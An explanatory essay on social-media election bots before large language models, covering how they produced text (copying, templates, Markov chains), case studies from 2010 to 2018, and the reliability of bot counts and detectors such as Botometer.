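# Election bots before large language models: how they produced text, what they achieved in 2016, and what they show about disinformation risk

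## Influence operations, bots and the ways they produce text

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. One of the first on social media took place in Massachusetts in January 2010. Four days before a special election for the United States Senate, nine anonymous Twitter accounts began sending people a link to a website that attacked the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. Science News reported that two computer scientists discovered only well after the vote that the site was registered to the American Future Fund, a Republican-leaning group in Iowa. Researchers use several competing names for this kind of activity, including "computational propaganda", "information operations" and "astroturfing" (fake grass-roots support).

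Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Howard (2016), in *How Pro-Trump Twitter Bots Spread Fake News*, relays an example from that year's presidential campaign, the claim that Democrats could vote on a different day from Republicans. An influence operation can also work without disinformation, by having many false accounts repeat true stories.

A bot is an account whose posting is controlled by software. Many are harmless, such as @big_ben_clock, a Twitter account that marks each hour as the London clock does (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*). A political bot poses as a person and posts for a political purpose. Before the American midterm elections of 2010, an account named @PeaceKaren_25 sent more than 10,000 tweets in a few months, almost all praising Republican candidates. A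 second account, @HopeMarie_25, reposted everything the first one sent and never wrote a tweet of its own. Reposting, liking or repeating existing content to make it look more popular is called amplification. The computer scientist Filippo Menczer suspected that both accounts were bots, although Science News used the word to include duplicate accounts that one person runs by hand.

In a hybrid account, people write the text while software posts it and follows other accounts. Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *On the influence of social bots in online protests*, call such accounts cyborgs and note that many news organisations have them. In politics, a troll is someone paid to run false personas by hand. The best-known employer of trolls is Russia's Internet Research Agency, but others were suspected of using them earlier. In April 2011 Anas Qtiesh, writing for Global Voices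 (2011), described a crowd of new Twitter accounts that insulted and threatened anyone who spoke well of the Syrian protests. Users believed that intelligence agents with poor written Arabic and English were typing the abuse.

After 2016, journalists often used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably, a habit that Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) criticise in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*. A person writes a troll's posts, but a bot's posts can come from a person, a list or a program, so calling an account a bot does not specify how its text was produced.

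### The four stages of an operation

An online operation has four stages: producing text, running accounts, getting the text seen, and changing a belief or a vote. The Massachusetts case shows each stage unusually well because Mustafaraj and Metaxas, who describe it in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (2017), happened to be collecting every tweet that named either candidate.

Producing the text took almost no work. The operators sent essentially one message, a false claim that Coakley opposed the employment of Catholics in emergency rooms, 929 times in 138 minutes, with small changes. They opened nine accounts within a quarter of an hour, under names such as CoakleyAgainstU, but failed to keep them running. Twitter noticed that each account was posting nearly once a minute and repeating itself, and suspended all nine.

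New accounts have no followers to read their posts, so the operators addressed their tweets to 573 particular users. Of these, 96 per cent had tweeted about the race in the four hours between the creation of the accounts and the first message. A quarter of the recipients, 143 people, reposted the message. Mustafaraj and Metaxas put the combined audience of these reposts at 61,732. That figure counts followers, so it is an upper estimate of how many people were shown the message, whether or not it changed their minds. One of the 143 was the journalist John Carney, who recognised the accounts as bots but still passed the message on, adding the comment "Wow! Political Tweetbots!"

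Nobody knows anything about the last stage. Coakley lost, but Science News judged it impossible to say whether the tweets had contributed. To find out, someone would have had to compare people who received the tweets with a control group who did not. This would have measured the persuasion effect, which is the change in attitude or behaviour that a message causes.

Mustafaraj and Metaxas later summarized the affair in five steps: register a website, create anonymous accounts, find a community that already cares about the topic, send its members the link, and wait for them to spread it. They matched each step to what young Macedonians did in 2016 when they pushed fake news into Facebook groups for advertising money. The steps do not include writing well, though the fifth requires a message that strangers want to repeat.

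### Five ways of producing the text

Operators and hobbyists have had five ways of filling the first stage. In rough order of appearance they are:

- Copying, in which software reposts what other people have written or posts messages that its operator wrote beforehand.
- Template generation, which makes many variants of one message by swapping words or phrases in fixed slots.
- Markov chain generators, which pick each next word from counts of what followed the last one or two words in some sample text.
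- Recurrent and sequence-to-sequence networks, neural networks of modest size that learn from examples to continue a text or to write one text in response to another.
- Large language models, very large neural networks that can write and converse on most subjects.

The political bots of the early 2010s relied mostly on copying. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe the typical social media bot as a fixed script that posts predetermined messages or copies other users in a predictable way, and so cannot take part in a conversation. According to Suárez-Serrato and colleagues, the crudest accounts repeated a hashtag (the keyword that groups tweets on a topic) with some stray punctuation, while other operators had hundreds or thousands of accounts repeat one carefully written message.

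### Political bots before 2016

Many operators wanted only to make a politician or a cause look popular. *Why fake Twitter accounts are a political problem* (Woollacott, 2014) reported that, according to researchers, the Institutional Revolutionary Party ran tens of thousands of bots in Mexico's 2012 elections to get its messages into Twitter's trending topics. In India, Narendra Modi's following grew by 28 per cent between January 2014 and polling day in May, to nearly four million. The analytics firm Socialbakers thought nearly half of his followers suspicious, and a thousand followers could be bought for about a dollar. Some months earlier, while Time magazine was monitoring Twitter for its Person of the Year award, thousands of the suspicious accounts had tweeted "I think Narendra Modi should be #TIMEPOY" at regular intervals, day and night, while a rival set of bots tweeted the opposite.

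However, fake followers are not evidence of who paid for them. When Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president in 2012, gained 141,000 followers in two days, some observers thought they were meant to make him look popular. Science News noted that others suspected a trick to make him look as if he had to buy followers.

Other operators wanted to drown out their opponents, so the quality of the text didn't matter. Alongside the abusive accounts in Syria, Global Voices identified at least seven that cycled through a fixed set of tweets every two to five minutes, all with the hashtag #Syria. The tweets contained photography, old sports scores and links to comedy shows. Anyone searching the hashtag for news of the protests had to dig through them, and a follow-up article on Global Voices pointed out that journalists by then relied on such searches. In Mexico, critics accused officials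 of the governing party of using bots to get the critics' hashtags blocked. Ian Urbina, in a New York Times piece that the Election Law Blog excerpted under the heading *Big political implications in this Ian Urbina piece in NYT's Sunday Review*, described bots that deliberately used the kind of repetition that had lost the Massachusetts operators their accounts, flooding the hashtags with identical posts so that Twitter's spam filter would block them.

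The Mexican accounts, nicknamed Peñabots after President Enrique Peña Nieto, first appeared in his 2012 campaign and later targeted protesters, according to Motherboard. Late in 2014, after 43 student teachers had disappeared, the hashtag #YaMeCanse ("I am tired") drew more than two million tweets in a month. When spam flooded it, users moved to #YaMeCanse2, the spam followed, and this continued up to #YaMeCanse25. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues ran the participating accounts through BotOrNot, a classifier that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. Based on the timing of their posts, BotOrNot scored 4 or 5 per cent as likely bots, and Twitter had already deleted a further 10 to 14 per cent of accounts. The team concluded that bots had probably played a critical role in disrupting the protest, but they had yet to test whether bot activity drove people from one hashtag to the next.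 Detectors can also give odd results, as when Woollacott found that BotOrNot gave the British prime minister's official account a 72 per cent chance of being a bot.

The closest study of a political botnet from these years concerns Syria again. Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016), in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, followed a network of 130 accounts that was active for 35 weeks in 2012, until Twitter shut it down. Its core accounts typically sent more than 1,600 tweets a week each, about half of them reposts of one another. The researchers then sorted roughly a thousand original tweets from the botnet, and as many from ordinary Arabic-speaking users, by content:

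| Content of tweets | Botnet | Ordinary Arabic-speaking users |
|---|---|---|
| News | 52.6% | 35.0% |
| Opinion | 12.4% | 45.3% |
| Topics unrelated to the war | 31.8% | 2.8% |

Much of the news linked to sites with ties to the Syrian state news agency. Abokhodair and colleagues concluded that the operators had not tried to imitate people, but the network still lasted eight months. This is evidence against the idea that a bot needs human-sounding text to survive. Survival is only the second stage, though. Of the 181 botnet tweets that reached the weekly lists of the hundred most reposted, 15 were reposted by accounts that probably belonged to real users. The most successful of those 15 were opinions, the kind of tweet that people in the sample wrote themselves. Fifteen tweets are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that content more like what people write might have spread further.

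### How "bot" came to suggest artificial intelligence

None of these operations depended on a program that could hold a conversation. Yet nine days after the 2016 presidential election, the New York Times reported that an "automated army" of chatbots had supported Donald Trump.

The mistake was easy to make because "bot" has several meanings. Gorwa and Guilbeault trace the word, short for "robot", through a series of barely related uses: background scripts on early computers, programs that index the web, hijacked machines that send spam and, once Twitter had grown, automated accounts. Chatbots have a separate history. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, played a psychoanalyst by answering typed remarks from a list of stock phrases, and Siri and Alexa are later examples. Gorwa and Guilbeault insist that most chatbots have little to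 do with social media bots. Other specialists distinguished the two less firmly. Samuel Woolley, in *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), wrote that social bots are "sometimes called chat bots".

Some Twitter bots did interact with users. In a 2011 contest, three teams released bots into a network of 500 Twitter users and earned one point for each target who followed their bot and three for each tweet in which a target mentioned it. Science News reported that the winning bot, "James M. Titus", finished with 107 followers and 198 mentions. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it and quickly became notorious.

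Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016), in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, defined "highly automated accounts" as those that posted at least 50 times a day with election hashtags. They acknowledged that a very active human might post that often. Their test measures posting frequency and doesn't show how the text was produced, and they mentioned neither chatbots nor artificial intelligence. Markoff (2016) reported their findings in the New York Times, in *Automated Pro-Trump Bots Overwhelmed Pro-Clinton Messages, Researchers Say*. He called the accounts chatbots throughout, defining them as "basic software programs with a bit of artificial intelligence and rudimentary communication skills". In the same article, Howard called them "yelling fools", and Markoff warned readers not to expect a real debate from one.

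Others repeated the label anyway. The next morning, Political Wire, a widely read American politics site, ran the headline *Pro-Trump Chatbots Flooded Social Media* (2016). The Oxford Internet Institute (2016), Howard's own department, reprinted the opening of Markoff's article on its website under nearly the same title. *Bots Trending Now*, a later article in the magazine Technology and Society, also described an effect, writing that the bots "are said to have swayed public opinion". Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley had counted tweets but had not measured anyone's opinion.

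### What better text could change

Whether the ability to converse would have made the accounts more effective depends on the operation's limiting factor, the stage whose improvement would most increase its total effect. In the earlier operations, that factor may have been poor text. Readers may have ignored clumsy posts, and platforms may have caught accounts by their duplicate wording, as happened in Massachusetts. If so, a program that writes like a person removes the main obstacle, and large language models make election manipulation much more dangerous than it was.

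But the operators may have had all the text they could use, from paid writers or by copying, and may have failed because few voters saw it or because those who did had already made up their minds. In that case, a better text generator would save them money but would not solve either problem. Twitter made a similar argument in reply to the Oxford findings. Its executives told Markoff that most people would not follow such accounts, so only people who looked for particular hashtags would see the posts. Twitter had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, more fluent text would not have brought the posts more readers.

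The two possibilities can also mix, because text matters at every later stage. Varied wording helps an account escape suspension, a striking message earns reposts, and a good argument may persuade readers. It is far harder to establish how many votes each of these effects changes than to count the tweets an account sent. As late as 2020, Woolley found little research that tied bots to large offline effects, and few scholars who had directly connected them to an election result (*Bots and Computational Propaganda*).

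## The 2016 election bots: what they posted and how they were counted

Whether better text would have helped the 2016 election bots depends partly on how they worked. A basic Twitter bot had four parts: an account, access to Twitter's application programming interface (API), a trigger and an action. The API let a program read and send tweets without opening the website. The trigger could be a keyword, a timer or a tweet from another account. The action was usually to repost something or send a stored message.

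### Building a bot

Grimme, Preuss and colleagues built a simple bot at the University of Münster and published its code, about 30 lines, in *Social Bots* (2017). They estimated that a moderately experienced programmer could write it in under an hour. Setting up the account took more effort because Twitter required an email address and a mobile number, but a fake address and an anonymously registered number were enough.

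The program monitored Twitter's live stream for tweets containing chosen hashtags or keywords and replied to the author of each match it received. Twitter passed on only part of the traffic, usually between 1 and 40 per cent depending on the topic. The Münster bot just said hello. Grimme and colleagues suggested that a political version could send one of several fixed statements to anyone who mentioned an issue, regardless of what that person had written about it. Such a bot doesn't need to understand the tweet it answers, because it only has to match a word.

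Operators didn't have to write even this much. In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) inspected several bots whose code was free to download. These bots could repost every tweet containing a given phrase, follow everyone who used it, search for news on a topic and post the links, or post prepared tweets over time. Some companies charged a monthly fee to run bots for customers.

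A bot that answers instantly at any hour is easy to spot, so Grimme and colleagues built a more lifelike version in a little under two days. Each copy had a profile that set its sleeping hours, breaks and posting rate, with some random variation. It took tweets and pictures from a database that people had filled, and it reposted tweets it had collected from others.

The software also found its own followers through follow-for-follow, a custom in which many users follow back anyone who follows them. It picked users to follow from the live stream, preferring active ones who had about as many followers as accounts they followed. It followed a few at a time, then unfollowed and blacklisted anyone who had not followed back within 24 hours. Unfollowing them kept the bot's follower and following counts in balance, since an account that follows thousands of people but has few followers looks like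 spam.

### An experiment with thirty bots

The Münster team worked with the German television station Pro7 to release 30 of these bots under invented names, and 27 of them ran without interruption. Half of the bots followed one another from the start, while the rest began with no followers. In eight days they gained about 1,350 followers, or roughly 45 per bot, without human help.

The bots then promoted two harmless, humorous hashtags. The campaign briefly reached Germany's top 100 trending topics but failed to start a real trend. When the team revealed the trick in a television documentary, it turned out that many followers had thought the bots were people. Some were angry or disappointed, and others were amused.

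People wrote all the posts for the hashtags. Grimme and colleagues had considered generating them automatically, but concluded that intelligent, creative text would have taken far more effort than the rest of the system. Templates would still have needed a human writer. Programs that learned patterns from examples were too rigid, and their repetition would have made the accounts less believable. The team also needed very little text, because thirty linked accounts could keep reposting the same message.

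People wrote the bots' posts, and the hashtags still didn't take off. The bots could run on their own and pass for people, but their audience was too small. A better text generator would have saved the team a small amount of writing. However, the trial lasted only ten days and the posts were jokes. The team also ran no machine-written posts for comparison, so the trial doesn't show how many followers the bots gained because of the good writing.

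### What the election accounts posted

Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets about the election from nearly 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October 2016. They listed a high ratio of reposts to original tweets among the signs that best separated bots from people. Ten of the 13 tweets they printed from accounts they had classified as bots are reposts. One passed on Donald Trump's own appeal to vote, and another advertised a rally by his running mate, Mike Pence, in Virginia. Thirteen hand-picked tweets can't give a reliable percentage, but the pattern fits the Syrian botnet of 2012, whose core accounts also reposted heavily. A bot that reposts copies a person's text, so its wording is as natural as that person's.

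*Bots, elections, and social media* (Ferrara, 2019) reports that people reposted tweets from suspected bots about as often as they reposted one another, but replied to the bots far less. Ferrara hypothesised that simple bots could not write anything engaging enough to start a conversation. If he is right, better text would have brought the bots more replies, but an operator who wanted a message to circulate had little need of replies when people were already reposting it.

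Adams (2017), in *AI-Powered Social Bots*, surveyed recent progress in neural networks, which could already produce convincing images and voices, and found no evidence that influence campaigns were using this technology. He called this "the scary part", because he expected they soon would. He thought most well-known bots were far from able to deceive a serious questioner. Adams wrote a short overview and did not search through accounts, so he could have missed an exception. But the Münster team's cost analysis gives a good reason to expect few exceptions, since an operator could repost messages for free or pay someone to write a handful.

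### Three counts of the bots

Three sources published widely quoted figures for automated accounts in the 2016 election, and each counted something different. Kollanyi and colleagues, the Oxford group whose 50-tweets-a-day rule led to the "chatbot" headlines, studied hashtags around election day. Bessi and Ferrara used the bot detector BotOrNot. Twitter (2018) reported to Congress on automated accounts it had linked to Russia.

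| | Kollanyi and colleagues | Bessi and Ferrara | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1–9 November 2016 | 16 September–21 October 2016 | "The election period" |
| What counted as a bot | At least 50 tweets a day with election hashtags | BotOrNot score above 0.5 | Automated, linked to Russia and tweeting about the election, in Twitter's own judgement |
| Accounts | 4,160 | About 400,000 | 50,258 |
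| Share of accounts | 0.1% of 3.7 million users | About 15% of 2.8 million users | 0.016% of all Twitter accounts |
| Share of tweets | 17.9% of 18.9 million | About 19% of 20.7 million | – |

The two academic teams both estimated that bots sent nearly a fifth of the tweets, but the match is mostly a coincidence, because Bessi and Ferrara counted almost a hundred times as many bots as the Oxford group.

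The few accounts that the Oxford group flagged averaged about 90 election tweets a day. The top 20 averaged more than 1,300, which is hard to explain without software. The group acknowledged that its rule also catches some very active people, and the rule misses any bot that posts only 40 times a day.

Bessi and Ferrara's figure of 400,000 bots is an extrapolation. Twitter limited how many accounts they could look up, so they ran BotOrNot only on the 50,000 most active, which had sent about 60 per cent of the tweets. Of these, 7,183 scored above 0.5 and were classed as bots. The researchers then assumed that bots were equally common among the other 2.7 million users. Those users had sent an average of three tweets each in the collection, and an account that posts so rarely would give an operator little amplification. The accounts that BotOrNot flagged sent 2.3 million tweets, which is 11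 per cent of the total rather than 19 per cent.

Twitter's percentage looks small because the company divided by every account on the platform, including those that never mentioned the election. Dividing the same 50,258 accounts by the 2.8 million users in Bessi and Ferrara's collection would give 1.8 per cent, more than a hundred times Twitter's figure. Twitter also left out any bots run by Americans or others, so its count can't be used to confirm or refute the academic counts.

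Kollanyi and colleagues found that highly automated accounts sent five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one. Much of that gap arose because, overall, tweets with only pro-Trump hashtags outnumbered those with only pro-Clinton hashtags by nearly three to one. Highly automated accounts sent 23 per cent of the pro-Trump tweets and 14 per cent of the pro-Clinton ones. Bessi and Ferrara's data show a smaller difference. Among users whose hashtags clearly favoured a candidate, BotOrNot flagged 11 per cent of Trump's supporters and 8 per cent of Clinton's.

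### How a bot detector works

Developers at Indiana University trained BotOrNot, which they later renamed Botometer, on accounts that someone had labelled "bot" or "human". The software computes more than a thousand features for each account, including its age, how often and when it posts, its follower count, whom it reposts, and the grammar and emotional tone of its tweets. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, then learns which combinations of features separate the two groups. It gives each new account a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher decides which score is high enough to call the account a bot.

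The developers reported that the detector had an area under the curve of about 0.94 or 0.95. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The proportion of flagged accounts that are bots also depends on how rare bots are, so a figure of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of flagged accounts are bots.

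Suppose that a study flags 15 per cent of accounts and that the detector catches 95 per cent of all bots. The flagged accounts are made up of the bots it caught and the humans it flagged by mistake. If *b* is the true share of bots and *f* is the share of humans wrongly flagged, then:

0.15 = 0.95*b* + *f*(1 − *b*), which gives *b* = (0.15 − *f*) / (0.95 − *f*)

If the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of humans, the true share of bots is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11 per cent. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent, the true share is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6 per cent. In that second case, a group of 1,000 accounts would contain 59 bots. The detector would catch 56 of them and wrongly flag 94 humans, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be human. If it wrongly flags 15 per cent of humans, a group with no bots would produce the same headline figure.

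### The dispute over false positives

Critics have found error rates in this range and well above it. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran the detector on accounts that obviously belonged to people. In April 2018 it flagged 47 per cent of the members of the United States Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4 per cent, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had since added those members to the training examples. But that month the detector flagged 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 36 per cent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also classified 61 per cent of the accounts on Botwiki, a catalogue of openly automated bots, as human.

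These rates should not be used to correct the 2016 count, because the groups are not typical Twitter users and the detector was a newer version than the one Bessi and Ferrara had used. The rates do show that an error rate measured on one group of people may be useless for another.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) reached a similar result more systematically in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They scored more than 4,000 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to American and German politicians, self-declared bots, and people and bots from the developers' own training data. The detector separated American politicians from bots well, with an area under the curve of 0.93, but it did less well with German politicians, at 0.77.

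The researchers then simulated a population in which 15 per cent of accounts were bots and applied a strict threshold of 0.76. Humans made up 41 per cent of the accounts that scored above it, and the detector missed about 80 per cent of the bots. A published count can therefore be too high or too low. Over the three months, 27 per cent of the self-declared bots in the main list crossed the threshold at least once, so a study's result could depend on the day of the test.

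Gallwitz and Kreil's more basic objection is that the method is circular. The best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. If bots are rare, only accounts with very high scores should be called bots, since most moderately suspicious accounts will be people. By moving the threshold, a researcher can get almost any answer between 0 and 100 per cent.

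Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9 per cent of the Twitter followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 52 per cent. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots among them. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough to give them a bot score near the maximum.

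Bessi and Ferrara tested only very active accounts, so inactive users could not have inflated their figure in this way. Gallwitz and Kreil's other sample is closer to the 2016 case. Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines, gave them a list of nearly 198,000 active accounts that had scored above 0.5, the threshold Bessi and Ferrara used. Gallwitz and Kreil checked 121 of them and judged 116 to be people, many of them doctors and scientists writing under their own names. The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as advertising research jobs.

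From this they concluded that they had "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot". That goes further than their evidence. They looked at two samples, neither from the 2016 election, and could inspect only accounts that still existed. Twitter had been suspending suspicious accounts for years, so the accounts most likely to be bots were also the most likely to be missing. Their narrower point, that nobody should trust a count of bots unless someone has looked at a sample of the accounts, is much harder to rebut. Bessi and Ferrara did look through the few hundred highest-scoring accounts, but they say they did so to make sure that no news agencies or parties were included.

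The developers have accepted part of this criticism. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser quote the advice on the detector's website that setting an arbitrary threshold "is probably not the best way to think about it", although many published studies did so. The developers also objected that some of the German politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom the detector had wrongly flagged and found one who had, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The critics acknowledged that a later version of the detector performed better, but thought its main weaknesses remained. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) then published a tutorial for researchers new to the tool, and continued to describe deceptive bots as a threat to public debate about elections and health.

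The Münster bots allowed a rare test of a bot detector on accounts that were known to be automated and built to pass as human. Grimme and colleagues ran the 27 continuously active bots through BotOrNot. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.60, with an average of 0.48. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would have caught 11 of them. As a group the bots scored higher than ordinary users, but no single score was conclusive. Their timing and friend networks looked no different from those of other German accounts. The language of their tweets was one of the features that did stand out, even though people had written the tweets. The team thought this was probably because the tweets used a lot of slang.

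Journalists often relied on weaker tools than this. *The bot scare* (Kazemi, 2019) criticised coverage based on Hamilton 68, a website that summarised what 600 Twitter accounts with a pro-Russian slant were discussing. News organisations repeatedly reported its results as the work of "Russian bots", but the communications director of the group that ran it protested that bots were only a small part of what it monitored. Kazemi, who makes bots himself, also described how a newspaper in Portland, Oregon, used an unreliable tool to report that 63 per cent of the governor's followers were fake. The city's mayor then asked the Department of Justice to investigate foreign interference. Kazemi applied the same standard to the newspaper's account and found that 42 per cent of its followers would count as fake.

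The Oxford group found that a few thousand hyperactive accounts sent nearly a fifth of the tweets on election hashtags in 2016. This finding is narrow, but it is the most solid one for that year. Many of the accounts probably used software. It remains unknown how many posed as invented people and how many belonged to real supporters with a scheduling program.

### Bots in 2016 and 2018

The same uncertainty applies to claims that bots became more common or more sophisticated after 2016. Ferrara reported that bots made up 21 per cent of accounts and sent 31 per cent of tweets in a collection from the 2018 midterm elections, compared with about 15 and 19 per cent two years earlier. But he had used a newer version of the detector, with a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5. According to the developers' guidance, the two thresholds were equivalent, and he reported that a higher one made little difference.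 He had also searched for different keywords, and the earlier figures were extrapolated from the most active users. These differences in method could easily explain the apparent increase.

The evidence that some accounts stayed in use is better. Ferrara found that hundreds of suspected bots from the 2016 election were also active in the French presidential campaign of 2017, and suggested that there might be a black market in reusable bots. He also identified about 245,000 accounts that had tweeted about the American elections in both 2016 and 2018, of which the detector classed roughly 12 per cent as bots. In 2016 these suspected bots posted at noticeably different intervals from people, especially in the range from ten minutes to three hours. By 2018 this difference had disappeared, and the tone of their tweets had moved closer to that of human users.

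Ferrara took this as a sign that bots were evolving to escape detection. That is plausible, since only accounts that survived two years of suspensions were in the sample, and the Münster team had shown that a programmer could easily imitate human timing. But people who posted obsessively during the presidential race and only occasionally during the midterms would also have stopped looking like bots. The 245,000 accounts sent 8.3 million of the tweets collected in 2016, about 34 each, and only 660,000 of those collected in 2018, fewer than three each.

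## Templates and Markov chains: the text generators of spam

Grimme and colleagues used human-written posts because their thirty bots needed only a handful. Spammers need thousands of different texts because email filters can block repeated copies of a message and search engines can discard pages that repeat one another. Hardly any of these texts have to convince a reader. Templates and Markov chains produced such texts with little effort long before 2016, and a political operator could have used either method.

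### Templates

Each slot in a template has a list of words or phrases that fit it, and a program picks one entry at random for every slot. The number of possible messages is the product of the lengths of the lists, so with *k* slots:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

Six slots with five entries each give 5⁶, or 15,625, messages, although the author has written only 30 entries.

Hobbyists were using the method in the 1980s. A. K. Dewdney described several of their programs in his June 1989 Scientific American column, which was later copied into a discussion on Usenet, a network of message boards (Purshottam's *Request for parody of Wm Shakesp. Sonnet 130*, 1994). One program, Rosemary West's POETRY GENERATOR, split the line "The tree dips its bare fingers" into three parts. West wrote between 100 and 400 substitutes for each part, enough for at least a million versions of the line.

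Despite their number, the variants have much in common. Two random messages from a six-slot template agree in about one slot on average, and they always share the fixed words and the order of the parts. This regularity makes it possible to identify the template. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier project in which Pitsillidis and colleagues ran spam-sending software in a controlled environment, observed the emails it composed, and worked out the template behind them. A filter that uses the template can treat all 15,625 variants as one message.

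A spammer can also skip the writing and run somebody else's article through synonym-swapping software, which treats every word that appears in its thesaurus as a slot to fill with a synonym. The software ignores context, so it may well turn "the right wing" into "the correct wing".

Winters (2019), in *Generating Philosophical Statements using Interpolated Markov Models and Dynamic Templates*, built a more careful version for TorfsBot, a Twitter parody of Rik Torfs, a former rector of the Belgian university KU Leuven. The program took a real tweet by Torfs, "Are there also atheists that don't believe in atheism?", and replaced its rarer words with words of the same grammatical type from one of his columns. The result, "Are there also popes that do not believe in the supreme being?", was grammatical, and its humor was accidental.

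Unlike a Markov chain, a handwritten template can guarantee that every variant supports the same candidate, provided the fixed words support that candidate and the author has checked the lists of alternative wordings. This made templates useful to people who later flooded American regulators with comments.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain generator needs sample text but no writer. If *h* stands for the last few words it has written, the probability that the next word is *w* is:

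P(*w* | *h*) = (number of times *w* follows *h* in the sample) / (number of times any word follows *h*)

The number of words in *h* is the generator's memory. It forgets everything before them.

Markov chains are named after the Russian mathematician A. A. Markov, who in January 1913 presented an analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's verse novel Eugene Onegin (Hayes 2013, *First Links in the Markov Chain*). In the 1940s Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories used the same idea to generate strings of letters, which rarely contained real words. Programmers later got readable results by counting whole words. According to *A Brief History of Markov Chains*, the computer magazine Byte published the source code of one such program, Travesty, in 1984. In *A Usenet article generator*, Buck (1986) let anyone copy and modify his program provided they did not claim to have written it. Anyone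 who wanted to generate Markov text for a political campaign in 2016 could therefore have used free software that was already thirty years old.

The best-known early generator was Mark V. Shaney, which Bruce Ellis wrote from an idea by Don P. Mitchell of Bell Laboratories. In 1984 it began posting to net.singles, a Usenet group about dating and relationships. It used the group's own messages as its sample and chose each word based on the previous two. One post included the phrase "spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt". Another, ten days after that year's presidential election, included "It looks like Reagan is holding back the arms of the American eating public".

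Some users were outraged and wanted someone to shut Shaney down. Others asked whether they were watching a secret artificial intelligence project, and Dewdney thought a few might have taken Shaney for a real and very disturbed person. He estimated that about half of the program's sentences were grammatical.

### Why a Markov chain cannot hold an opinion

Freitas and colleagues illustrate the method with a sample of three sentences: "I like turtles", "I like rabbits" and "I don't like snails". Suppose that the generator remembers one word. Every sentence starts with "I". In the sample, "like" follows "I" twice and "don't" follows it once, so the generator picks "like" with probability 2/3 and "don't" with probability 1/3. After "don't" it always writes "like". After "like" it picks one of the three animals, each with probability 1/3. Multiplying along each path gives every sentence it can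 produce:

| Sentence | Calculation | Probability | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like turtles | 2/3 × 1/3 | 2/9 | Yes |
| I like rabbits | 2/3 × 1/3 | 2/9 | Yes |
| I like snails | 2/3 × 1/3 | 2/9 | No |
| I don't like snails | 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 | 1/9 | Yes |
| I don't like turtles | 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 | 1/9 | No |
| I don't like rabbits | 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 | 1/9 | No |

The new sentences have a combined probability of 4/9. All are good English, and all reverse an opinion in the sample. This happens because the generator chooses the animal based only on the word "like", whether or not "don't" came before it.

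The generator avoids this problem if it chooses each word based on the previous two. After "I like" it can write only "turtles" or "rabbits", and after "don't like" only "snails". But then it can produce only the three original sentences, each with probability 1/3.

According to Winters, a longer memory gives more grammatical sentences but copies more of the source, while a shorter one gives original text that is closer to random. A larger sample reduces this trade-off but does not remove it. In thousands of tweets, many pairs of words occur in several places, so a generator with two words of memory can jump from one tweet to another wherever they share a pair. TorfsBot blended generators with different memory lengths, favoured the longest, and discarded any result that already appeared in the sample.

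For a political operator, the reversals are worse than the bad grammar. Suppose the sample contains only two sentences, "Smith is honest" and "Jones is corrupt". With one word of memory, half of the output calls Smith corrupt or Jones honest. Using only posts by Smith's supporters would not prevent this, because a supporter could write both sentences. With two words of memory, the generator again only copies the sample, which the operator could do by reposting. When the generator does produce new sentences, some may support the other side.

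*Measuring Global Similarity between Texts* (2014) mentions a political satire that used this weakness. Someone in Denmark wrote a Markov program called automogensen to show how little meaning there was in a political commentator's articles, and challenged readers to tell the real articles from the fakes.

### Writing for search engines

Nonsense matters less in text meant for machines than in text meant for people. Search engines rank pages partly by the words on them and the links between them, so spammers built sites that contained the right words and linked to the page they wanted to promote. *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring* (Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon, 2008) describes link farms made of thousands of generated pages, as well as spam emails and blog comments filled with random text. Baisa and Suchomel found so many fake sites while collecting web pages for language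 research that they had to develop a way to remove them (*Detecting Spam in Web Corpora*, 2012).

Google's rules for websites treated both methods as spam. *Google's Cutts*, Schwartz's article on Matt Cutts, then Google's head of search spam, listed the company's examples of automatically generated content. They included text from "automated processes, such as Markov chains" and text made by automated synonym-swapping. A later version of the list, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google doesn't want your AI-generated SEO spam content*, also includes text that makes no sense to the reader but may contain search keywords.

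Comments needed even less writing. Google gives the example of a forum comment that reads "Thanks, that's great info!" above a signature stuffed with phrases about pizza in San Diego, which are there for the search engine. The thanks would fit under almost any article, so the spammer can post the same words everywhere.

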